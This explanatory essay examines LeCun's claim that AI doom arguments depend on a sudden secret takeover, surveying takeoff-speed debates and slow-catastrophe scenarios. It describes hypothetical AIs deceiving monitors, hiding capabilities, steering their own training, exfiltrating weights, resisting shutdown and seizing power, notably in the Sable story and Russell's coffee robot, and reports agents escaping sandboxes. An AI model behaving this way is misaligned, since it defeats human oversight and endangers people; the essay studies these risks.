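# Yann LeCun's claim that AI doom assumes a secret, overnight superintelligence takeover

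## What does LeCun say the case for AI doom assumes?

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who helped to invent deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks and underlies nearly all of today's AI. He began working on neural networks in the 1980s, when most people thought the idea fantastical, according to TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He spent more than a decade at Meta, where he became chief AI scientist. He now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds AI to model the physical world.

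Hinton and Bengio have come to fear that AI could end in catastrophe for humanity. LeCun often says this is nonsense. He likes to name Eliezer Yudkowsky as an opponent. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued since the 2000s that a machine far cleverer than people would probably kill them all. One of LeCun's main complaints is that, as he sees it, Yudkowsky and others imagine the catastrophe starting when someone finds the secret of machine intelligence and switches on a machine that takes over at once. LeCun argues that if AI doesn't arrive like that, people will have time to find and fix their mistakes.

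Superintelligence, in this debate, means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Journalists tend to use the word more loosely. Giella (2026), for example, describes it as "AI with intellect beyond human capability" in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar: an AI about as capable as a human across most mental tasks. Fortune (2025) conflated the two when it described AGI as "human-or-better intelligence". LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is itself quite specialised, and he prefers "human-level AI". At Meta, his group called its goal Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he said they pronounce it like the French word for "friend".

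Alignment means making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers, or humanity, intend. A doomer is someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control; the label is usually pejorative. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A hard takeoff lasts minutes to days, too short for anyone to react, while a slow takeoff lasts years and visibly affects the world before superintelligence arrives. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed in 2008 with Robin Hanson, an economist who expected AI to come gradually, like the Industrial Revolution. LeCun also firmly believes AI will come gradually.

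### What he has said, and where

LeCun's early argument was about the motives of AI systems rather than the speed of a takeover. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in a Scientific American article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", that AI systems would not try to dominate humanity because they would have no drive to do so.

In the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. LeCun discussed the proposal with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun sorts the people who signed the letter by motive. At one extreme he puts the fear of a sudden catastrophe, "AGI being turned on at one point and then eliminating humanity", and adds that few people really believe in this. He also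 thinks it very unlikely that people smart enough to build a superintelligence would not be smart enough to give it good objectives, which is a claim about the difficulty of alignment, not speed.

Two Fortune journalists reported LeCun's remarks at a Meta research showcase for the press in Paris on 13 June 2023. Kahn (2023), in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, reports that he dismissed the fear that people will accidentally create a superintelligence that escapes before they notice. LeCun said that people "are not stupid enough to roll out infinite power" to systems nobody had thoroughly tested in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that he called the idea of AI as a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous" and said that if you realise a system isn't safe,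 "you just don't build it". He accepted that machines would one day outsmart people, though not for many years.

Later that year, LeCun told TIME that "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world" claim that if you get a superintelligent system slightly wrong and turn it on, "it will immediately take over the world and escape our control". He compared this to filling the first transatlantic jet with a thousand people without a test flight.

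LeCun gives the fullest version in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024. He says that the doomers' scenarios depend on a set of assumptions and that most of these are false. The "first assumption" is that the arrival of superintelligence "is going to be an event", in which people figure out the secret and turn on a superintelligent machine. "Because we'd never done it before", the machine then takes over the world and kills everyone. LeCun instead expects people to start with systems about as smart as a cat or a parrot and work their way up, adding guardrails (built-in limits on what a system may do) and correcting them as they go. He expects many groups to do this at once, so humanity will not face "a single rogue AI".

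LeCun has not softened his position since. When The Wall Street Journal asked him in October 2024 whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he replied that this was "complete B.S.", a comment TechSpot repeated. At an AI summit in India in 2026, he argued that AI's economic effects would also be gradual. French Tech Journal reports that he does not believe in a "singular, identifiable point where the economy is going to take off".

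By autumn 2026 the subject was much less hypothetical, because AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside systems. Forlini (2026) interviewed LeCun for Fortune on 1 October, under the headline *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, summarizes the same interview but applies "zero concerns" instead to the rogue agents, which LeCun blamed on badly designed sandboxes. Constantin also reports that LeCun does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The two versions convey much the same attitude, but having "zero concerns" about a string of real incidents is more striking, so quotations need to make clear which is meant.

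On 12 October, journalists in Seoul asked LeCun about calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. According to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also argued that AI evolves step by step across many fields, so no AI with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule over people.

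### The parts of the picture

Taken together, LeCun's statements describe a scenario with four parts: someone finds a secret, a sudden event occurs when the machine is turned on, nobody has tested the machine properly beforehand, and a single AI becomes dominant, with nothing of comparable strength to oppose it.

Refuting one of these assumptions doesn't automatically refute the others. A laboratory could test a system for months and still see it do something unexpected on the day of release. A sudden jump in ability could happen at five companies in the same month, leaving no single dominant AI. LeCun's evidence against each assumption is also different.

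LeCun also brings up some of these assumptions much more often than others. Suddenness comes up every time: in the talk with Ng, Kahn's account of Paris, the TIME interview, the Fridman interview and Seoul. The lack of testing comes up in Paris and in TIME, and he hints at it in the Fridman interview with the remark about never having done it before. He explicitly rebuts the assumptions of a single rogue AI and of secrecy only in the Fridman interview.

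People often attribute to LeCun the claim that doomers believe a secret lab will build a godlike AI that takes over the world overnight, but this version is a composite. His many posts on X tend to criticize one part at a time, such as a hard takeoff or the wish to dominate, and none seems to combine secrecy, a "godlike" machine and an instant takeover. The phrase "infinite power" in his Paris remarks is about the closest he comes to "godlike". The composite is not very unfair to him, since all four parts appear within a couple of minutes in the Fridman interview, but it does change the meaning of one word.

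### Two meanings of "secret"

In the Fridman interview, LeCun clearly uses "secret" to mean the key to something, as in the secret of good bread, rather than something people are hiding. He rejects the idea that somebody will "discover the secret to AGI" and then turn on a machine. A few minutes later, he says the doomers' mistake is to think that people will "figure out the secret". Neither remark involves concealment, since the discoverer could publish the method the same day and the scenario would be the same.

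LeCun thinks no single discovery will suddenly produce human-level AI, because it requires several separate components. In his view, it needs systems that can learn from video how the world works, hold large amounts of memory, reason, and plan at several levels of detail. Each of these is its own research problem, and someone then has to get them all to work together. He told Fridman that this would take "at least a decade and probably much more", partly because there would be problems nobody had run into yet.

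He also told Fridman that intelligence is a collection of skills, not a quantity, so you can't rank a human above an orangutan on a single scale. This would also be a reason to doubt that there is a single threshold, though it is slightly at odds with his own forecast that machines will start at the level of a cat and improve from there.

Fridman raises the possibility of a hidden project in the same conversation. He asks whether LeCun can imagine a breakthrough followed by something like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. LeCun says no, and adds that news of any breakthrough would spread quickly. He therefore rejects the idea of a hidden project, but he doesn't list it among the things doomers assume.

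The two meanings raise different questions, one about speed and the other about warning. A key discovery could make AI's abilities jump by supplying a missing piece. Progress inside a hidden laboratory could be gradual and still shock everyone outside. Evidence that AI research advances by many small steps would count against a key discovery but not against a hidden laboratory.

### What exactly is "preposterous"?

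"Preposterous" is the word most often quoted from LeCun on this subject, and it has been applied to at least three different ideas. In Kahn's report, it refers to an accidental superintelligence that escapes before anyone notices. That is close to the sudden takeover, but the description is Kahn's paraphrase and only the verdict is in LeCun's words. In Taylor's report of the same event, it refers to the much broader idea that AI gravely threatens humanity. TIME uses the word in its introduction and in a question, but LeCun doesn't repeat it in his answer.

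In his conversation with Fridman, LeCun instead calls it "just preposterous" to infer that AI systems more intelligent than people will eliminate them, as more intelligent species have sometimes done to others. He calls the assumption of a sudden event "false" and the idea that getting the guardrails slightly wrong would kill everyone "ridiculous". In a 2023 post on Twitter (now X), he also described the claim that intelligent systems will inevitably want to take over as "preposterous".

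LeCun treats the claim that an intelligent AI would want to dominate as a separate argument, which he calls "another fallacy". He thinks evolution gave the desire to dominate to social species with hierarchies, such as humans, baboons and wolves. Orangutans, in his view, are nearly as smart as people but lack this desire because they are solitary. "There's no correlation between being intelligent and wanting to take over", he told TIME. He argues that an AI would want power only if someone built that desire into it.

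If he is right about this, the speed of takeoff hardly matters, since a machine with no interest in power could appear overnight and still not seize any. If he is wrong, gradual progress helps only to the extent that people notice the problem and manage to correct it. He also mentions to Fridman the worry that AI might eliminate people "simply because they don't care about us". His orangutan example doesn't address this worry, because indifference can do harm without any wish to dominate, as when a developer drains a marsh where frogs live. LeCun has to rely on his guardrails to prevent that kind of harm, and he admits they will sometimes be wrong and need correcting.

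### Who is supposed to believe it?

LeCun has not been consistent about who holds this view. In the talk with Ng, he says few people really believe that an AGI will arrive on one day and wipe out humanity soon after. In TIME, he attributes the belief to "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world". With Fridman, he first blames science fiction and Hollywood for the idea of a secret and a switch, then about four minutes later presents almost the same idea as the first assumption of AI doomers in general.

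These can be reconciled, because an argument can depend on an assumption that the people making it have never stated and might even deny. Few people may believe in an overnight takeover, while many hold fears that make sense only if one is possible. That would be a serious criticism, and a more interesting one than the charge that they have watched too many films. But LeCun would have to show that the argument fails without a sudden takeover, and in the Fridman interview he only asserts that the doomers' scenarios rely on one.

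## Has anyone held the view LeCun describes?

Yudkowsky described a scenario very like LeCun's when he debated Hanson in person in June 2011, so LeCun's picture doesn't come only from Hollywood. Yudkowsky said that he and his colleagues tended to imagine a "brain in a box in a basement". According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he described a small team of programmers who gain some deep new insights, combine them with published research and go down to their basement to build an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. An intelligence explosion follows, in which the AI uses each improvement to find the next.

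Yudkowsky also said he expected a single project to cross the threshold. His own institute, then called the Singularity Institute, planned to keep its most important insights private and "hope that everyone else releases their results". So in 2011 he had in mind both a secret key to machine intelligence and a group hiding it.

But he guessed that building a mind would take about ten more insights as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and "definitely not one". He also said that the machine would eventually be faster than people at everything, but "possibly not the first time you boot up the code".

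### The argument with Hanson

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already debated in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, mostly about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* places their 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The two later collected both debates in a book.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky at that time expected the change to take from hours to years, depending on the starting point, but not decades. LeCun's "immediately" fits the shortest of these estimates, while the longest would leave time for an election, some new laws and several generations of AI models.

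Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about where an AI takeoff would happen as much as about how fast. As Yudkowsky understood him, Hanson thought that intelligence comes in many small pieces, which different groups develop in different places, so nobody gets far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that it comes from a few big systems working together, and that the first AI with all of them would have a huge advantage. His main evidence was that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people, only smaller, yet play no part in the economy and lead no branch of science. He admitted that he was reasoning from a single example.

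Parts of both sides' predictions now look dated. Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has moved much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI built in a basement looks just as dated, now that the leading models come from companies with enormous computing budgets. He conceded in 2021 that deep learning had scaled and generalised earlier and faster than the view he had defended against Hanson implied.

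### Bostrom's three speeds

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the idea of takeoff speed to a wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguishes between a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one, which lasts months or years, and a slow one, which lasts decades or centuries. People now often use "slow" for a takeoff lasting a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate.

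He also gives a simple formula for the speed:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, people supply all of the effort. Once the AI does most of the work, the effort grows with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, and if improvements get easier to find, it grows faster still. But if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, intelligence grows at a steady rate. The formula doesn't determine which of these will happen, so most of the disagreement is about recalcitrance.

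Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable and an explosive one likely, partly because computers already beat brains on speed and memory. In the reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, one reader put the point this way: if an AI lacks only quality of thought, it becomes superintelligent the moment its thinking reaches human quality. The discussion also raised the obvious objection that developers would already have used those other advantages while the AI was still below human level.

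Bostrom argued that in a fast takeoff, the leading project would probably finish before any rival had started. It could then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough to dominate the world. He thought a slow takeoff would more likely leave several projects with comparable power. LeCun is therefore right that the classic literature links a sudden event to a single dominant AI, though Bostrom presents the dominant AI as a consequence of the sudden event, not as a separate assumption.

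### The argument with Christiano

By 2021, Yudkowsky's main opponent on takeoff speed was Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher. Christiano expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now grows roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 25 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year, which anyone reading the economic news would notice.

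Christiano reasoned that if you can build something impressive today, you could probably have built a slightly worse version a bit earlier, and that version would already have been useful. He applied this to self-improvement too, arguing that before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it.

One of Yudkowsky's answers was that smooth progress can look sudden to the people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society changes completely the year it goes from 66 to 200, though the underlying trend is the same.

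Another was that the economic warning might never come. Governments could hold back useful AI, for example by keeping self-driving cars off the roads for years after they worked, so it might hardly show up in the growth figures. An AI with plans of its own might also hide how capable it was until it could take over.

Yudkowsky also doubted that progress would be smooth. He argued that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that flew, rather than quadrupling the wingspan of someone else's failed one. He thought the first transformative AI would likewise come from someone discovering how to make machines truly intelligent, not from a larger version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. This is about as close as anyone comes to LeCun's line about figuring out the secret.

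The two men discussed chimps at length. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimps for science or technology, so there were still easy gains for it to stumble on. AI companies, he said, are always looking for useful abilities and would pick up such gains along the way. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, agreeing that progress should look at least somewhat different when people deliberately aim for general ability. He still expected a fast takeoff because he thought an AI working on its own design would break whatever trend human researchers had set.

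Christiano's view supports LeCun less than it might seem to. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A takeoff lasting about a year could easily count as fast under his test about world output, so his estimate is not the chance of an overnight takeover. But a year is not much time for the patient correction that LeCun is counting on. Even Christiano's slow takeoff is dramatic by ordinary standards, since it requires AI to transform the economy before superintelligence arrives.

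### LeCun and Yudkowsky on Twitter

LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter in April 2023. LeCun called the hard takeoff scenario "utterly impossible". He also said that people already know how to keep superhuman entities in line, because they use the law to control corporations, which can do far more than any one person.

Yudkowsky answered that a corporation isn't superhuman in the way that matters. "Humans really scale very poorly", he wrote. He argued that all of Meta's employees, armed with spears, could overrun one defender with a spear, but that people's thinking doesn't add up in the same way. He cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat a huge international team guided by grandmasters. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant in every respect than John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found computer science.

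The chess example favors Yudkowsky's point somewhat, because a chess team makes only one move at a time, however many people it has. A thousand people can build a car factory that no genius could build alone. But Yudkowsky needs only the narrower point that on some tasks, such as finding a flaw in a plan that nobody else has noticed, a crowd of ordinary people doesn't match one much cleverer person. The fact that laws written by people can bind a company made of people therefore doesn't show that they could bind something that outthinks all of them.

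The history of corporations doesn't clearly support LeCun either. The East India Company conquered much of India with its own army. Britain took the company's territories away, which is the kind of correction LeCun has in mind, but not until 1858, too late for many of the people the company had ruled.

LeCun then accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering about an asteroid that doesn't exist and of making people depressed. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun, as a leading employee of Facebook, had contributed to many cases of teenage depression.

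In another reply from the same days, LeCun wrote that without a semi-credible design for such an AI, people were "discussing the sex of angels". At worst, he added, nobody would find a good way to make the systems safe "and we won't deploy them". That last claim depends on developers recognising that a system is unsafe and then holding it back, not on takeoff speed. They could fail to do so even if they had ten years.

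LeCun also knew that not everyone on the other side shared Yudkowsky's expectations. In a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that month, he said he doubted that a fellow Turing Award winner, apparently Bengio, was worried about "a Yuddite-style uncontrollable 'hard takeoff'", and thought his concern was political, economic and environmental disruption. That makes it harder to excuse LeCun's later habit of treating the sudden event as something doomers in general assume.

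### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky's fullest recent scenario is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of his institute. The middle part of the book tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic.

The story begins much as LeCun would expect. Galvanic runs Sable overnight on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 AI chips for 16 hours. After an hour, Sable is thinking in a way the company's monitoring can't follow, according to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was unsolved when the book came out, because that would attract attention. It also works out how to solve the problems so that its next round of training will strengthen its plans. In the morning, the engineers are pleased with the results.

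After that, the story is much slower. Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers a few days later. Copies steal the model's files, get hold of 2,000 chips and tamper with a smaller version, Sable-mini, which the company then releases to the public. Sable spends the next two months gathering money and influence. Three months after that, rival AI projects become its main worry, and it sabotages as many as it can reach. It then engineers a virus that gives people cancer. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity is dead, and survivors depend on Sable-mini to design their treatments.

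Sable doesn't become a superintelligence until three years after it leaves the laboratory. Before then it can't safely redesign itself, because more training might change its goals, which gives it an alignment problem of its own. Once it understands its own workings, its progress speeds up, and it develops molecular machinery in about a week. The doomers LeCun describes expect a takeover immediately after superintelligence arrives, but in this story an AI that isn't yet superintelligent does most of the taking over.

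The whole world knows about Sable and much of it is a customer, so there is no secret laboratory. Only the AI's intentions are hidden, even from Galvanic, the company that made it. Galvanic has also done safety work. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by AI in Context, quotes a passage in which the company has tried its half-dozen "clever tricks" for preventing escapes on earlier models. The tricks worked on those models but fail on a new one that thinks differently.

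The story does keep some of the old picture. Galvanic uses a training method nobody has tried before, and one AI ends up with everything. AI in Context, which made a video of the story, left out some of Sable's more exotic abilities and still thought the plot worked, since more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. That judgment isn't evidence of what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

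Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details of their scenario are illustrative. In *Resources for Part II*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it "isn't a prediction", because a story that combines even a few plausible choices is unlikely to happen exactly as told. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose it because it is "plausible and easy to write". They list other ways it could start, including one with no breakthrough, in which AI spreads gradually through the economy and people keep patching its faults until one day it is able to push them aside. They offer only the ending, in which humanity loses, as a real prediction.

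This seems a bit too easy, because if critics can't object to the details, it's hard to see what would count against the story. But the authors say critics should instead address the general arguments in the first part of the book, which "ultimately carry the case".

### Expecting a fast takeoff and needing one

LeCun has good grounds for saying that Yudkowsky expects AI to take off fast and has long thought the takeoff likely to depend on a few key insights and produce a single winner. If LeCun means that Yudkowsky expects nobody to test the machine, he is wrong, because Yudkowsky expects people to test it and be misled by the results. The hidden basement was a fair description of Yudkowsky's view in 2011, but it doesn't fit the 2025 book.

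None of this shows that Yudkowsky's argument depends on a fast takeoff. A person can forecast something without making it a premise of their argument. Suppose you tell a friend not to drive home drunk, and you expect the crash to happen at the first sharp bend. If the road turns out to be straight, your warning still holds, because driving drunk is dangerous on a straight road too.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose Anna gives a fast takeoff a 70% chance. She thinks catastrophe is 95% likely if takeoff is fast and 90% likely if it is slow, which makes it 93.5% likely overall. If LeCun convinces her that a fast takeoff is impossible, her estimate drops only to 90%. Ben gives the same numbers as Anna, except that he thinks catastrophe is 10% likely if takeoff is slow. His overall estimate starts at 69.5% and drops to 10% if LeCun convinces him too. A fast takeoff is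 therefore close to a premise of Ben's view but hardly matters to Anna's.

Yudkowsky is much more like Anna. According to *Book review if anyone builds it everyone dies*, the book's thesis is that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence with anything close to current techniques under anything like present conditions. The thesis doesn't specify how fast this would happen. *The Problem*, a statement of his institute's case, does argue that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long, partly because developers can add computing power far more easily than evolution could enlarge the brain. But an AI could take several years to pass that level and still end up far beyond it.

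Whether he is right could still depend a great deal on speed. Lawfare's review of the book lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. If that period is long, people might get enough practice that the 90% in Anna's slow case would be much too high.

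## Does the argument need a sudden event?

The basic argument for AI catastrophe has four premises, and none of them mentions speed:

1. People will build AIs far more capable than themselves.
2. They won't be able to make sure that these AIs have the goals they intended.
3. Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
4. Once the AIs are capable enough, people won't be able to correct them.

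If all four are true, people will probably lose control to machines that want something else, whether that takes a weekend or thirty years.

LeCun accepts that people will eventually build such AIs, but he disputes the rest of the argument. Speed mostly affects whether people can correct them. A sudden takeoff would leave no time to do so. Even without one, an AI might hide its faults until it was strong enough to resist, or people might depend on it so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm.

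Since at least 2016, LeCun's critics have made the case for AI risk to him without relying on a sudden takeoff. That February, he wrote on Facebook that a robot takeover would need many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. The AI would also have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable". Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute, responded on his blog with *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He agreed that any danger was probably decades away, but said he knew of nobody who worried about malevolence. The worry, he explained, is that an AI will do harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

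Muehlhauser quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Russell argues that a system optimising something that depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extremes. For example, a powerful AI told to grow as much wheat as possible may destroy a river that its instructions didn't mention.

### The robot that fetches coffee

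Russell argued with LeCun in 2019, after LeCun posted his Scientific American article on Facebook. Russell described a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. He framed this as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent choosing actions to earn rewards. The robot's best plan is to press the button, though nobody has given it hatred or a desire for power.

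Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and the person will switch the robot off first with probability p. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected payoff is 1 − p. If it presses the button, it gets 1, so it presses the button for any p above zero, however small. But if pressing the button reduces the robot's payoff by c, it gets only 1 − c, and it presses only when p is greater than c.

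Most replies to Russell amount to saying that c would be large. Zador, LeCun's co-author, pointed out that a robot that kills people risks retaliation. LeCun said that engineers would put safeguards in the objective, just as they put brakes in cars, and would make sure they could add more later. He also noted that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

These are sensible things to do with a coffee robot. But c has to be large for every harmful shortcut the machine might find, including ones its designers haven't thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant, said there were too many caveats to write into an objective, and that companies would be tempted to sell AI before they had got it right.

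LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective, and concluded that people must be able to change it when something goes wrong. His example was Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier when that turned out badly. Russell said this "makes my point for me", because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that connects billions of people. LeCun thought the episode "unremarkable", since the company had noticed the side effects and dealt with them.

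Facebook's software did nothing to stop its engineers from changing it, so the episode provides little evidence about the case that worries Russell. LeCun suggested that their remaining disagreement was about whether people might accidentally build a powerful system with bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable objectives".

None of this requires a hard takeoff. Bengio, who also took part, worried about "the gradual increase in power of some agents", including companies and governments as well as AIs. He thought that cleverer agents would find it easier to exploit gaps in the rules, and that their mistakes would do more harm. When LeCun claimed that something can only threaten humanity's existence if it is designed to, Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. It is an imperfect one, because climate change is unlikely to kill everyone, but it shows that people can watch a problem grow for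 decades without fixing it.

The coffee robot example shows that a harmful shortcut can be the best plan in a model, but not that real AIs will tend to take such shortcuts. Other researchers have tried to prove more general results, known as power-seeking theorems. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading ones face five challenges. A later *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, whose author often sided with Russell and Bengio, still found that "confusion hangs thick in the air" and warned that the exchange could disorient a newcomer. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book similarly complain that its main chapter on misaligned goals relies on a dialogue between aliens and a story about an imaginary AI called Mink, with almost no experiments on real models.

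If objections like these succeed, they undermine the argument whether a takeover would be sudden or gradual. LeCun would then not need to say that his opponents imagine a sudden event.

### Two slow routes to catastrophe

Christiano, who argued with Yudkowsky about takeoff speed, described a slow catastrophe in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He says failure probably won't look like the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He agrees with LeCun on this point but still thinks AI could go catastrophically wrong.

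In the first half of the essay, the problem is that machine learning is best at achieving things people can measure. Suppose a city trains AI to reduce reported crime and make residents feel safe. At first, the easiest way to do this is to prevent crime, but later it may be easier to hide failures and discourage complaints. Companies likewise end up profiting by manipulating customers and regulators, and investors who want to improve the world have advisers who persuade them that they are doing so.

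Christiano expects people to notice these problems and fix them for a while, much as LeCun does. But as the systems get more complicated, people need help from AI to judge whether the fixes are working, and they have to train that AI on something measurable too. People gradually lose the ability to control what happens, and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

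The second half is closer to the usual story of AI takeover. Training might produce some AIs that seek influence for its own sake, because an AI that wants influence has a good reason to score well in training. While these AIs are weak, they make themselves useful and look harmless. A few misbehave in obvious ways, as when an automated company steals its customers' money, and people respond by looking harder for bad behavior. This works only while the people or programs checking the AIs are better at finding bad behavior than the AIs are at hiding it. Eventually, society relies on AI so much that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once, and then a war or a large cyberattack sets off a chain of failures.

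That ending is sudden even though powerful AI arrives gradually, just as a bank can weaken for ten years and then collapse in a day. LeCun tends to treat a gradual arrival as if it guaranteed that any loss of control would be gradual too.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that doesn't require any AI to plot against people. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. A government funded by taxes on workers has to keep them productive and reasonably content, and it needs soldiers who will obey orders. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines do the policing, the government can ignore its citizens more safely. Something similar already happens in some countries where oil funds the government.

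Kulveit and colleagues see the same process in the economy, where AI replaces human labour, and in culture, where AI produces a growing share of what people read, watch and talk to. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, and people who talk to AIs all day may come to object less to handing things over to them. A firm or country that refuses to make these changes falls behind those that make them.

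This version hardly depends on the premise that AIs seek power, and each AI could even do what its owner asks. But it requires people to be very passive. They would have years to vote and strike, and they could ask their AIs for help if the AIs were really obedient. The owners of the AI companies would still be human, so the result might be rule by a few very rich people instead of everyone losing control. LeCun told Fridman that many doomers don't trust people or their institutions to do the right thing, which is a fair description of the disagreement about this route.

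### LeCun's turbojets

LeCun's best argument is that gradual progress lets people learn from their mistakes and improve the guardrails as they work up from cat-level systems. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he admits that designing the guardrails won't be simple and that he doesn't expect a mathematical proof of safety.

He often compares this to the turbojet. A jet engine runs at very high temperatures for many hours at a time, yet people happily cross oceans on planes with only two. Engineers made this safe by fine-tuning the design over decades, without discovering a general principle. LeCun says they didn't need a separate group to work on safety, because a better engine is also a safer one. By October 2026 he was more confident still, saying in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet, 박 reports.

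Many technologies became safe in roughly this way. It would have been foolish to stop engineers in 1940 from building an engine until they could prove that a modern airliner would never crash. People who say that nobody can yet explain how to control a superintelligence are asking for something similar. LeCun is right that some of the answers may come only from working on real systems.

But when TIME printed the comparison in 2023, its editors added a note that the trial and error behind today's aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers, shows how this can happen. De Havilland tested it extensively before it entered service in 1952. In January 1954, a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its Comets, addressed the likely causes, and resumed flights in March.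 Another Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank, repeatedly changed the pressure, and found that the metal cracked from fatigue far sooner than expected.

This story partly supports LeCun, because people found the fault and later jets were much safer. But they could do so because a crash killed only the people on board, investigators could examine the wreckage from the seabed, and the plane couldn't detect a test and behave differently during it. LeCun's remark about safety groups also leaves out the regulators who decide whether an engine may fly and the independent investigators who work out why planes crash.

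When Fridman interviewed him, LeCun agreed with critics that large language models "are not controllable". His guardrails are for what he calls objective-driven AI, which would work out each answer by optimising an objective with the guardrails built in. Nobody has built a human-level system of that kind, and the most capable AIs today are based on language models. In Seoul, however, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. If he was right in the Fridman interview, years of gradual progress in language models might not provide much practice with the guardrails he has in mind.

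### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's main answer to this kind of optimism is that people have to get the "first critical try" right. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he uses the phrase to mean the first time people run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. He argues that trial and error works well until that point, but that a failure of alignment then would kill everyone and leave nobody to try again.

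The definition doesn't specify how long it takes to reach the dangerous level. Yudkowsky clearly thinks speed makes things worse, and he lists fast gains in ability as a separate problem that might break several safety measures at once. But even if people took twenty years to reach the dangerous level, there would still be a first time they reached it. The same is true of the no-breakthrough scenario on his book's website, in which people keep patching an AI's faults until it can push them aside.

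Talking about a single try may be misleading, though. An AI that could do a billion dollars' worth of damage will probably come before one that could kill everyone, and people would learn a lot from its failures. Yudkowsky replies that those lessons may not apply to a stronger AI. A weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well, because it would lose a fight, but that reason disappears once it is strong enough to win.

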